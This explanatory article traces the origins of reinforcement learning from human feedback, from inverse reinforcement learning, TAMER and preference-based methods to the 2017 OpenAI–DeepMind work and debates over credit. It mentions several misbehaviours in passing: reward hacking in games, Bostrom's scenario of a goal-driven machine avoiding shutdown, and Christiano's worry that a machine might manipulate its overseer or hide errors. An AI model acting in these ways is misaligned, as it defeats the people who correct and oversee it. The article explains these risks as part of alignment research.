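# The role of AI safety researchers in originating reinforcement learning from human feedback

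## What learning from human feedback is, and what is claimed about its origin

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. People look at two things the system has done, such as two answers to the same question, and say which they prefer. A second program learns from many such choices to predict what people will prefer, and developers then train the system to behave in ways that this program scores highly. The method became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it is now a standard step in making chatbots.

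AI safety teams at OpenAI and Google-owned DeepMind did much of the decisive work on learning from human feedback between 2017 and 2020. AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems, especially future ones more capable than people, from doing serious harm. Admirers credit these teams with inventing the technique that made AI useful to ordinary people, while critics blame them for making AI easy to sell. Academic researchers had been training machines on human preferences for years, mostly without thinking about catastrophic risks. Different people built different parts of the method, so any judgment about credit has to start with who built each part.

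### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. The part of the system that chooses actions is called the policy. A rule called the reward function gives those actions a numerical score, and training gradually shifts the policy towards actions that earn high scores. In a chess program, the policy picks the moves, and the reward function can be as simple as one point for a win and nothing for a loss.

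A reward function is easy to write for chess because the rules define winning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives two harder cases, a household robot and a car in a busy city, and nobody has a formula for a suitable reward in either. A designer can instead reward something measurable that usually accompanies success, but the policy may then learn to increase that measurement without succeeding, which researchers call reward hacking. The survey's examples include programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points and others that collected intermediate rewards but never reached the goal. Such failures do little harm in a game, but the same fault in a care robot could injure someone.

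RLHF replaces a hand-written rule with a learned one. People do not have to define good behaviour; they only have to recognise the better of two examples, a judgment researchers call a comparison. Alternatively, people can demonstrate the task, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from their behaviour. But Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this works only where someone can give a good demonstration, and that the machine then has difficulty outperforming the demonstrator. Comparing examples takes less skill than demonstrating a task, just as someone who cannot sing can still tell which of two singers is in tune.

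### From text predictor to chatbot

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers make one by pretraining, which means adjusting the program on an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the internet, until it predicts each next piece well. The pretrained model contains a great deal of information but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

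Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The difference cannot be attributed to RLHF alone, because Tülu's makers also used other kinds of further training, but it shows how much further training as a whole can change a model's responses.

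One of those other kinds is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers piece by piece. RLHF works on the answer as a whole, and it also teaches the model what to avoid, because each comparison marks one answer as worse. Lambert thinks it mainly affects style, such as whether a reply to somebody panicking about a presentation is brusque or kind. He also favours what he calls the elicitation interpretation, which holds that training after pretraining mostly draws out abilities the model already has. If that is right, RLHF did a good deal to make a chatbot's knowledge usable but did not supply that knowledge. Making it usable is the part of the achievement that both admirers and critics have in mind.

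### The training loop

For language models, the method has three steps. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning to produce a model that can follow requests. They then have it write several answers to the same request, ask people to compare them, and use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes in a text and outputs a single number predicting how people would judge it. The reward model replaces a hand-written reward function. Finally, the language model, now the policy, answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read the answers in this last step, so a limited number of human judgments can guide training on far more answers. Developers can repeat the last two steps, using new comparisons of the improved model's answers to refit the reward model.

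The reward model only estimates what people want, so training too strongly for a high score can make the answers worse even as the score keeps rising. This is known as over-optimisation. A common safeguard is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which lowers the reward more the further the trained model's outputs drift from the original model's.

Turning a pile of choices into numerical scores takes some mathematics, and the usual formula is much older than the field of AI safety. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, for ranking items that people compare two at a time:

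P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 10.11, is 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose A.

A person now makes the choice, and the training procedure computes a loss, a measure of how badly the prediction did. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If the person chooses B, to which the model gave only 27%, the loss is −ln(0.27), or 1.31. Training changes the reward model so as to reduce the total loss over all the comparisons, and surprises move it more than confirmations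 do. With a choice of A, the pull on each score is 0.27, upwards for A and downwards for B. With a choice of B it is 0.73 in the opposite directions. One full step of that size would take the prediction for A from 73% up to 82% in the first case, and down to 39% in the second. (Real training takes much smaller steps, and adjusts the reward model's internal settings instead of the scores themselves.)

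If 73 people in 100 prefer A, the scores stay where they are because the opposing adjustments cancel: 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73. The formula thus recovers the strength of a group's preference from individual choices of "A" or "B". Only the gap between the scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a high score means only that people would probably prefer that answer to one with a lower score, not that the answer is good.

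The formula also puts everyone's preferences on one scale. If half the people want short answers and half want long ones, the two kinds get nearly equal scores, which don't show the disagreement. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay critical of the companies that use RLHF, makes the related complaint that taking a fuzzy average of people's interpretations is easier than dealing seriously with their disagreements, and is good enough for a product.

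### Who gets the credit

Public accounts of RLHF's origin tend to name Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and now runs Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

Amodei describes himself as the co-inventor of RLHF. Business Roundtable's *Dario Amodei*, a profile from an association of American chief executives, also calls him "the co-inventor", and World Economic Forum's *Dario Amodei* repeats his own sentence word for word, so neither profile adds much independent evidence. The Forum's profile also calls him "co-creator of ChatGPT", which credits him with what other people later did with the method. Amodei had left OpenAI well before ChatGPT appeared, and the phrase makes sense only as a reference to earlier work that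 the product drew on.

Descriptions of Christiano's role vary, sometimes on a single page. The notes to a podcast interview, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, state that he "invented RLHF", while the spoken introduction says he "helped invent" it. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, a report for Forbes Australia, calls him the researcher "behind" the method and, in a caption, "an architect" of it. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, was more careful when it appointed him to its board in 2026, writing that he had "contributed foundational work". NIST, the American standards agency where he went to work on AI safety, credits him with pioneering work on "a foundational technical AI safety technique", a description that assumes the method's purpose is safety. The narrowest credit, and the easiest to check, is in *Paul Christiano*, a biographical note from METR, a nonprofit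 that evaluates AI models, which says that he led the research on one paper, the 2017 *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*.

Scholarly accounts give less support to the claim that OpenAI researchers invented the method. Kaufmann and colleagues trace its modern form to preference-based reinforcement learning, the academic field that learns behaviour from comparisons or rankings instead of numerical rewards, and they report that two groups introduced it independently in 2011. The 2017 paper used the older name, and "RLHF" came into use in papers from 2021 and 2022. Whether anyone at OpenAI invented RLHF therefore depends partly on what the name covers. If it covers all learning of behaviour from human comparisons, the method is older than OpenAI, which was founded in 2015. However, Kaufmann and colleagues note that in practice people associate "RLHF" with learned reward models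 and deep RL, meaning reinforcement learning with large neural networks. Under that narrower meaning, the case for crediting the 2017 paper with the invention is much stronger.

The critics are less interested in who came first. An essay in The Gradient argues that RLHF is "almost exactly tailored to build better products" and that its real forerunner is the marketing focus group. It says that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise", and that training on people's preferences produces a chatbot that sounds good, which is not the same as being good. The essay does not accuse the researchers of insincerity. Its evidence is that the method suits the market closely, which is true, but a method can suit a product without anyone having designed it for one.

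Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work, "while well-intentioned", speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Some people in the safety community apply the same reasoning to RLHF. They argue that it turned erratic text predictors into products companies could offer customers, and that the money that followed paid for more powerful systems.

Field reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described the method at a public lecture in November 2026 as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards a system for scoring well rather than for helping anyone.

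### Four claims and a test of motive

People who praise safety researchers for reinforcement learning from human feedback and people who blame them for it both conflate four claims: that the researchers invented the idea, that they made it work at scale, that they predicted it would matter, and that they caused its adoption. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

Who invented the method is a question of priority, and the dates on papers can settle most of it once people agree on what the idea was. The statistics date from 1952 and preference-based reinforcement learning from 2011, so any claim that the 2017 paper invented the method has to be about a particular combination of parts. Making the method work at scale is a matter of engineering, and the evidence for it comes from experiments, including how hard the tasks were, how large the models were, and how many human judgments the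 training used. A team could deserve nearly all the credit for making the method work at scale and very little for the idea.

A claim that someone predicted the method's importance should be supported by a statement they made beforehand, specific enough that it could have turned out wrong. The statement should also include what they expected the method to be important for. Someone who expected human feedback to help control machines smarter than people, and then saw it make a chatbot more polite, was right that it would matter but may still have been wrong about why.

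The claim that safety researchers caused the adoption of RLHF is the hardest of the four to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without their work. Safety researchers developed RLHF at OpenAI, which later used it in ChatGPT. But chatbots might still have had RLHF, or something equally good, if those researchers had spent the same years on other problems. Admirers and critics depend equally on this claim. If the industry would have arrived at the method at about the same time anyway, the researchers deserve less credit for making AI useful and less blame for making it saleable.

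Work can reasonably be counted as safety-motivated if the researchers gave the risks of advanced AI as a reason for it at the time, or if it came from a team set up to study those risks. Reasons first given after the method became famous do not count.

The 2017 research meets both criteria. In *Learning from human preferences*, the post that announced the result, Amodei, Christiano and Ray (2017) present it as a step towards safe AI. They argue that it would be better not to need goals written by hand, because getting one slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. They also name DeepMind's safety team as collaborators. The paper's abstract instead begins with the need to communicate complex goals to RL systems if they are to "interact usefully with real-world environments", and it presents the method as needing little enough human oversight to be practical. The two reasons are compatible,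 and the same people may well have held both. They may also have chosen which reason to give based on the audience, emphasising risk to readers of a company's blog and practicality to reviewers for a machine learning conference.

So the test can show that safety was among the reasons for a piece of work, but not how much it mattered compared with curiosity, ambition or an employer's need for a product. Team membership does not show this either. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei* records that he led several teams at OpenAI on long-term safety, including work on how to embed human preferences in future powerful systems, and also led the efforts to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models from which OpenAI's commercial products grew.

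## Academic methods for learning a reward, 1998 to 2016

In 1998 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is to find a reward function that would explain some observed behaviour. Control engineers already knew a version of the problem. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits the first formulation to Kalman, who studied it in 1964 as the inverse problem of optimal control.

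Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) had a scientific motivation and a practical one. A biologist who models a foraging bee has to assume what the bee is maximising, and the bee may well be weighing nectar against flight distance, time and the risk from wind and predators. IRL would let the biologist estimate those weights from the bee's behaviour. In practical applications, a machine that watches an expert could learn the expert's goal, which is more useful than a record of the expert's movements. For example, if the expert crosses a room and the floor later becomes slippery, the same movements may fail, but the machine would still know that the goal is to cross the room.

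*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms two years later. Its abstract lists the same two uses, acquiring skilled behaviour and finding out what a natural system is optimising, and gives no safety motive. Russell later became one of the best-known academics warning about advanced AI, and in 2016 he and others adapted the idea to that concern as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The earlier work is about modelling bees and learning skills from experts, and does not show that concern.

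### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

In a simple example, a robot can be on its charging dock or out on the floor, and at each step it can go to either. An observer sees that it always goes to the dock and stays there. The reward is d for a step on the dock and f for a step on the floor, and each step counts for 0.9 as much as the one before it. Researchers commonly use such a discount to keep long-run totals finite. A robot that stays on the dock forever collects d + 0.9d + 0.81d and so on, or 10d in total. A robot that starts on the floor and then goes to the dock for good collects f + 9d. Starting on the dock is therefore better by d − f, so the observed behaviour is optimal whenever d is at least as large as f.

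Many rewards pass that test. The two places could be worth 1 and 0, 100 and 99, or 0 and −5. Both could also be worth 0, since every policy, including the one the observer saw, would then be equally good.

The ambiguity matters when the world changes. Suppose someone fits a heavy door in front of the dock, and pushing through it carries a one-time penalty of 5 units of reward. If d is 1 and f is 0, a robot on the floor gains 9 by moving to the dock for good, so it should go through the door. If d is 0.1, it gains only 0.9 and should stay where it is, even though both rewards explained its original behaviour perfectly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell with noticing in 1998 that the problem remains even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour, so watching the robot for longer would not help.

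Ng and Russell proved a general version of the test. In a world with finitely many states, where a₁ stands for the action that the observed policy takes, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a holds the probabilities of moving between states under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount, 0.9 in the example. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R lists the long-run values of the states, which for the robot are 10d and f + 9d. The inequality requires that the states the observed action leads to be worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. A reward of zero in every state always satisfies the inequality.

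Ng and Russell added rules of thumb about what a good explanation looks like to choose among the rewards that pass. The Gradient's tutorial *Learning from humans* describes two of them. The first prefers the reward under which the observed action beats the next best one by the widest margin, with a limit on how large rewards can be. The second subtracts a penalty that grows with the total size of the rewards. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a review of the wider field, describes this penalty as a way to encourage simpler, smaller rewards. In practice, the penalty tends to leave most states with no reward.

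For the robot, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the two rules together mean maximising 2(d − f) − λ(|d| + |f|). The margin counts twice because there are two places, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, the best choice is 1 for the dock and −1 for the floor, which scores 2. With λ at 3, any nonzero reward adds more penalty than margin, so the best choice is zero everywhere, the useless answer that the rules were supposed to exclude. The rules produce a single answer, which a computer can find efficiently by linear programming, but that answer depends on the λ the researcher picks.

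Ziebart and colleagues offered a more principled solution in 2008. Their maximum entropy method treats the demonstrator as noisily optimal, meaning that it can make mistakes but is more likely to choose better behaviour. In the simplest case, the probability of a course of behaviour is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. For a choice between two courses, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula that developers now use to train reward models. A reward of zero no longer explains everything, because under that reward the robot would go to the dock only about half the time, and the observer saw it go every time.

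### Learning to drive from a demonstration

Earlier, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had found a way to work despite the ambiguity. Their example was highway driving, where a driver balances following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and the curb, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They wrote that although they could both drive, they did not believe they could confidently specify the weights for these factors. They wanted to remove this difficulty because conversations with engineers in industry and their own experience with robots had persuaded them that it was "a significant barrier to the broader applicability" of RL.

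Their method takes recorded demonstrations and a list of features, meaning measurable facts about a situation such as which lane the car is in. It assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights. Suppose the only features are collisions and time in the right lane. A policy's total reward is then the weight on collisions times its discounted count of collisions, plus the weight on the right lane times its discounted count of steps there. If the machine's two counts match the expert's, its total reward matches too, whatever the weights are, so the machine does not need to find the true reward.

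Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with a random policy and finds the reward weights that give the expert the largest advantage over it. It then uses ordinary RL to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to its collection, and searches for new weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a small advantage. Abbeel and Ng proved that it ends after a limited number of rounds, and that some policy in the collection, or a random mixture of several, does nearly as well as the expert on the expert's own reward.

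The algorithm's first test used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. Moves went wrong 30% of the time. The expert was a program that already acted optimally. The algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's score than methods that copied the expert's actions directly, because it only had to learn which regions were worth visiting.

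In the second test, one of the researchers served as the human expert and drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm used five features for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One style, "nice", put avoiding collisions first, and another, "nasty", meant hitting as many other cars as possible. After 30 rounds the researchers looked over the resulting policies and picked one for each style, and each drove recognisably like the demonstration. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one.

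The experiment included unsafe driving to test whether the algorithm could reproduce whatever style it was shown. RLHF is similarly neutral, since a reward model will fit whatever judgments people supply. The last step also resembled RLHF in a smaller way. A person watched how the policies behaved and chose an acceptable one, though the algorithm learned nothing from that choice.

### Rewards from a human trainer

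Other researchers had people react to a program's behavior instead of demonstrating what it should do. In 2001 Isbell and colleagues described Cobot, a program in a text-based virtual world called LambdaMOO, which took actions on its own initiative and received rewards from users. Its learning algorithm treated those rewards as an ordinary reward signal, like points in a game, and did not build a separate model of what people would reward.

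Knox and Stone (2008), at the University of Texas at Austin, introduced *TAMER* ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), in which a program learns a model of a person's feedback. The person watches the program act and sends positive or negative signals, for instance by pressing a button. The program treats each signal as a labelled example and fits a function that predicts how the person would react to a given action. It then chooses the action with the highest predicted reaction. Once its predictions are good, the program can continue without the person's feedback.

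They tried it on Tetris, in which a player stacks falling shapes and clears a line by filling a row. The program described the board with 22 hand-chosen features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes buried under blocks. It predicted the trainer's reaction to a placement by multiplying the change in each feature by a weight and summing the results. If the weight on holes is −0.2 and a placement creates one hole and changes no other feature, the program predicts −0.2. If the trainer responds with −1, the error is −0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to −0.28, which makes the program slightly less likely to bury holes.

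Nine people trained the program, four of them with no background in computer science. By the third game it cleared 65.89 lines on average. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that had learned from the game's own score:

| Method | Average lines at game 3 | Best average | Games needed for best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational RL | 5 | 50 | 120 |
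| Policy iteration | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method with RL | 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The program learned much faster at first with human trainers, but its best performance was much lower. The figure of three games also understates the human effort, because Knox and Stone (2009) explain in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that the trainers had practised on two earlier runs and that the figures come from the third. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think the program could get any better. Knox and Stone suspected that their simple learning rule, or their use of a linear formula to represent a person's reactions, limited the program.

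The 2009 paper added a second task, Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth in a valley to build enough momentum to climb out. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to judge single actions, so the program divided each feedback signal among the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. With nineteen trainers, it did better on average than a well-tuned conventional algorithm over the first five attempts, and about equally well after that.

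The stated purposes were to cut the number of costly trials and to let people who cannot program teach a machine what they want. Knox and Stone did mention danger, writing that a self-driving car should not learn by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians. But this concern is about accidents during training and would apply even to a machine of very modest abilities. They gave no reasons related to the risks of advanced AI. DARPA, the American military's research agency, supported both this work and Abbeel and Ng's, which shows that the subject had ordinary sources of funding but is little evidence of motive.

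Their reasoning is otherwise close to the later case for RLHF. They too argued that judging a performance is easier than giving one, and they pointed out that the correct behaviour for a machine that serves people sometimes depends on what a particular person prefers.

TAMER uses its model of the trainer's reactions to choose actions directly, whereas in RLHF the developers of a modern chatbot use the reward model to train a separate policy. TAMER chooses the next action with the highest predicted reaction and does not plan for reactions further ahead, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken long-term consequences into account. For this reason, Knox and Stone said that their algorithm should not count as RL.

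Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the program improved, so that a move rated "good" in the first game might earn nothing in the fourth. They therefore gave recent signals more weight. Asking people to compare two performances avoids some of this problem, because they don't have to apply the same standard of "good" over time.

### Learning from comparisons

Two groups introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, and they asked for different kinds of comparison. Akrour and colleagues asked an expert to compare a robot's whole performances. The robot carried out a candidate policy, the expert ranked the result against earlier ones, and the computer used the rankings to estimate how good any policy would be. The computer then used that estimate to help choose a new candidate, and the cycle repeated. The group tested this method with one robot in a maze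 and with two robots interacting.

In a 2012 follow-up, they explained why comparisons were useful. An engineer working with a swarm of robots can seldom write a reward function for each robot or demonstrate what each should do, but can still see that one swarm behaves better than another. The new version also chose which performances to show, to make each ranking as informative as possible, and about two dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy for Mountain Car and for a simulated cancer treatment. In a third paper, in 2014, they allowed for the user making mistakes.

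Cheng and colleagues compared single actions instead. From a given state, their method tried each available action, simulated what followed, and ranked the actions by their outcomes. A learned ranking rule then predicted the best action in new states. They too used a simulated cancer treatment, which shows why someone might want to avoid numerical rewards. A conventional reward function has to assign a number to a patient's death so that the computer can weigh it against the size of a tumour, while a ranking only requires specifying that survival is better.

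In 2012 a program by Wilson and colleagues showed an expert two short runs of behaviour from the same starting point and asked which was better. From the answers it calculated which policy the expert most probably had in mind, and it picked further pairs that would narrow the possibilities. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) sorts earlier work by whether the method learned a reward function. It lists Wilson's method as learning a policy directly from preferences, and the method in Akrour's 2014 paper as learning a reward function, as RLHF does.

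The closest precedent for a chatbot came from Sugiyama and colleagues, also in 2012, who worked on dialogue systems. They took people's ratings of whole dialogues, turned them into pairs in which one dialogue was better than the other, and fitted a reward function to the pairs. They then used the reward function to train the part of the system that decides what kind of remark to make next. They presented this as an improvement on IRL, which treats every example as equally worth imitating and so cannot use the fact that some dialogues went badly. Their method combined human judgments of conversation, pairwise preferences, a learned reward and reinforcement learning ten years before ChatGPT. The problem was far smaller than a language model's, however, because the system chose among types of remark and did not compose free text.

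These researchers wanted to program robots, plan treatments and run dialogues without having to choose a numerical reward for everything that matters. None of them was part of a team set up to study the risks of advanced AI.

### What the early methods could not do

Much of this work depended on the designer choosing the right features in advance. Abbeel and Ng listed this as an open problem, along with learning rewards more complicated than a weighted sum of features. A reward function built on chosen features cannot reflect anything its designer left out. In Tetris, column heights and buried holes capture most of what matters, but no comparable list exists for what makes a good answer to an arbitrary question.

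The tasks were also small. Mountain Car has two variables, position and speed. The 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind describes Akrour's later experiments as covering small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom are the independent ways a thing can move, and a walking robot may have dozens.

The experiments often used no human feedback. Cheng's rankings came from simulated outcomes, and Wilson's expert was a program that answered according to the researchers' own mathematical model. Such a program is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but it was inconsistent only in the ways the model specified, so a method that worked with it could still fail with tired or careless people.

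TAMER used human trainers, who had to watch in real time and respond within moments. This conflicts with one of Kaufmann and colleagues' criteria for the methods they survey, which is that the machine should not have to wait for the person and the person should not have to be there continuously. They regard this as key to making the approach practical. A program that needs millions of steps of practice cannot have somebody watching all of them.

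Academic researchers were already working on the features, which neural networks can learn from raw data. From 2013 onwards, neural networks had allowed RL systems to master video games directly from the screen. The Gradient cites two attempts to use them in IRL. Wulfmeier and colleagues used neural networks to represent reward functions in 2015, and Finn, Levine and Abbeel used them in 2016 to learn a robot's objective from demonstrations. Before the 2017 paper, then, academics had learned neural-network rewards from demonstrations and, separately, simpler rewards from comparisons. None of the work described here had learned a neural-network reward from comparisons and tested it with human judges on large tasks.

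### The surveys' verdicts and the change of name

Kaufmann and colleagues start modern RLHF with the two papers of 2011, but they have some stake in that choice, because one of the colleagues, Eyke Hüllermeier, also co-wrote the Cheng paper. The 2017 paper supports the case for Akrour, even though this weakens its own claim to originality. It acknowledges that its algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014, and presents the difference as one of scale and complexity.

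The starting date also depends on how RLHF is defined. The survey includes any approach in which human feedback sets the objective, and it counts numerical ratings, corrections and advice as feedback. By that standard Cobot qualifies, and the history starts in 2001 at the latest. The survey nevertheless begins the modern line in 2011, because it sets apart the early methods that learn directly from human rewards and concentrates on those that infer an objective from less direct evidence. TAMER does not fit neatly into this division, because its feedback is a direct reward but it also learns a model that predicts human approval, the feature most people now associate with RLHF.

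IRL gets less recognition. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, remark that the RLHF literature seldom mentions it, although learning a reward from behaviour is closely related to learning one from preferences. They attribute this to the engineering path by which a stable version of RLHF emerged, in which people improved what worked and had little occasion to go back to the older theory. Lambert's textbook gives the same explanation. It fits the later papers better than the earlier ones. The 2017 paper cites Ng and Russell as the option for cases where someone can demonstrate the task, and Zhang and colleagues describe the paper's goal as the same as IRL's, with a human preference in place of a human policy.

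The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came after the methods. Lambert notes that some early papers used "reinforcement learning from human preferences". Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Askell and others at Anthropic and 2022 publications from OpenAI for the present name. At first the new name meant the same thing as "preference-based reinforcement learning". Some writers have since narrowed "preference-based" to methods that learn a policy without a reward model, while others still include methods that use one. "Human feedback" has widened to include other kinds of judgment. The new name has probably affected who gets credit, because people who search for it will find the companies' papers well before they find anything from 2011.

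### Which parts safety researchers did not invent

Academic work had already covered the three steps of modern RLHF, leaving little of the basic idea for anyone at OpenAI or DeepMind to invent. The first step is imitating examples, and in 2004 Abbeel and Ng could already cite 1989 work on copying a demonstrator's actions. The second is fitting a model to human judgments, which TAMER did in 2008, and the 2011 papers introduced comparisons. The third, training a policy against a learned reward, was part of IRL from the start. Akrour's group also went back to the expert with new behaviour after each round of learning, and by 2012 it was choosing its questions so as to need fewer of them.

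Most of these methods did not lead directly to the next. The dialogue work of 2012 is strikingly similar to what OpenAI did with ChatGPT, but that does not show that anyone at OpenAI built on it. Whether anyone did makes no difference to who had the idea first, but it does matter for the claim that safety researchers caused the method's adoption. By 2017, comparisons, learned rewards and human judges had all been in print for at least five years, but no one had yet made them work together on a task too large for hand-made features.

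## Why safety researchers turned to human evaluation, 2014 to 2016

The academics who first trained machines on human preferences wanted easier ways to program robots and plan treatments. Between 2014 and 2016, a few people arrived at similar methods because they worried about far more powerful machines. They argued that such a machine may do great harm if its goal is slightly wrong, and that nobody knows how to write the right goal down. But people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not have specified, so perhaps a machine could learn from their judgments.

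### A goal that nobody can write down

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who build a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. The most influential modern account of this worry is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In one example, a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. A more intelligent machine could understand that nobody wanted this and still have no reason to stop. Bostrom also argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, so people might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

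Bostrom doubted that anyone could write human values out as code and looked for indirect routes. In one of them, value learning, the machine has a fixed goal but must discover what it is, as if someone had written the values on paper and sealed them in an envelope. The machine would have to use other evidence to infer what was probably written. The proposal left open what the evidence should be and how a machine would collect it. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley and Paul Christiano each proposed an answer based on human behaviour or judgment.

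### Approval instead of goals

In December 2014 Christiano suggested building "approval-directed" machines, which would not pursue goals. For each available action, such a machine estimates how highly a human overseer would rate it after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. This closely resembles TAMER, which picked the Tetris move its trainer would probably like best, but Christiano's aim was to avoid building a capable machine with a flawed goal.

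He expected the approach to fail less severely. If Hugh is tired and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will behave carelessly too, and Hugh will probably notice, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who could fix it. Hugh's job is also easier because he only has to judge the next action, not define a good future for the whole world.

The drawback is that Arthur does only what looks good to Hugh. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are strong, which may not be the strongest. To fix this, Christiano proposed improving the overseer and the machine together, with each generation of machines helping people judge the next. He had always planned human ratings as a starting point, and he did not expect unaided people to supervise machines much cleverer than themselves.

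Hugh also has to choose his ratings with care. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across despite the risk. If Hugh instead rates an unnecessary detour 0.995, the expected rating of a detour rises to just over 0.995 and Arthur takes it. Comparisons have the same weakness as the first set of ratings because they record only which action was better, not how much was at stake.

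Readers objected that Arthur might find an action that brainwashed Hugh into approving of it. Christiano replied that Arthur gains nothing from an action that raises all of Hugh's ratings equally. If action X would add 0.2 to all of Hugh's ratings, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 above X, Arthur still chooses Y. Christiano accepted that this protection was incomplete, because Arthur might expect a manipulated Hugh to approve of the manipulation, and that expectation could be self-fulfilling.

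In 2016 Christiano turned to the practical problem of choosing rewards for a reinforcement learning system so that it learns to behave well. He considered three sources of reward, and each had a serious fault:

- A person can judge the system's behaviour directly, or compare two examples of it. But a system that draws a picture by copying an existing one needs to have seen only that one, while a judge who wants to be sure that the picture is original would have to know them all.
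- The system can imitate a person. But if an expert stacks blocks quickly and topples the tower one time in a hundred, a clumsier machine that copies the expert's speed may topple it every time, and it never sees anyone stack slowly.
- The system can infer a reward from the person's behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). But an expert who always builds a perfect tower gives no evidence about whether a tall tower or a stable one is better when the machine cannot manage both. The inferred reward must also then judge the machine's behaviour, so the problem of the copied picture returns.

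He concluded that direct judgment looked more promising than IRL unless someone found a better way to represent the inferred reward. To deal with the copied picture, he suggested training the machine to explain how it had produced its work, though he did not know how to do that reliably.

### A robot that does not know its goal

Russell's group kept the idea of a goal but left the robot uncertain about what it was. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addressed two faults in ordinary IRL. First, a robot that infers a person's reward function and adopts it as its own will try to get coffee for itself after watching someone make coffee every morning. Second, ordinary IRL assumes that the person behaves as if the robot were not there, whereas someone who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee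 is.

They described the situation as a game with two players, a human and a robot:

1. Chance sets the state of the world and a quantity θ (theta), which represents what the human wants.
2. The human sees θ. The robot knows only how probable each possible value is.
3. In each round, both players see the state of the world and choose an action, and each sees what the other did.
4. Both receive the same reward, which depends on θ, and the robot uses the human's action to update its probabilities.

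The robot is trying to earn a reward it cannot yet calculate. Learning more about θ helps it earn that reward, so it has a reason to watch the human and ask questions. The human has a reason to teach, because the robot's mistakes lower the reward for both of them.

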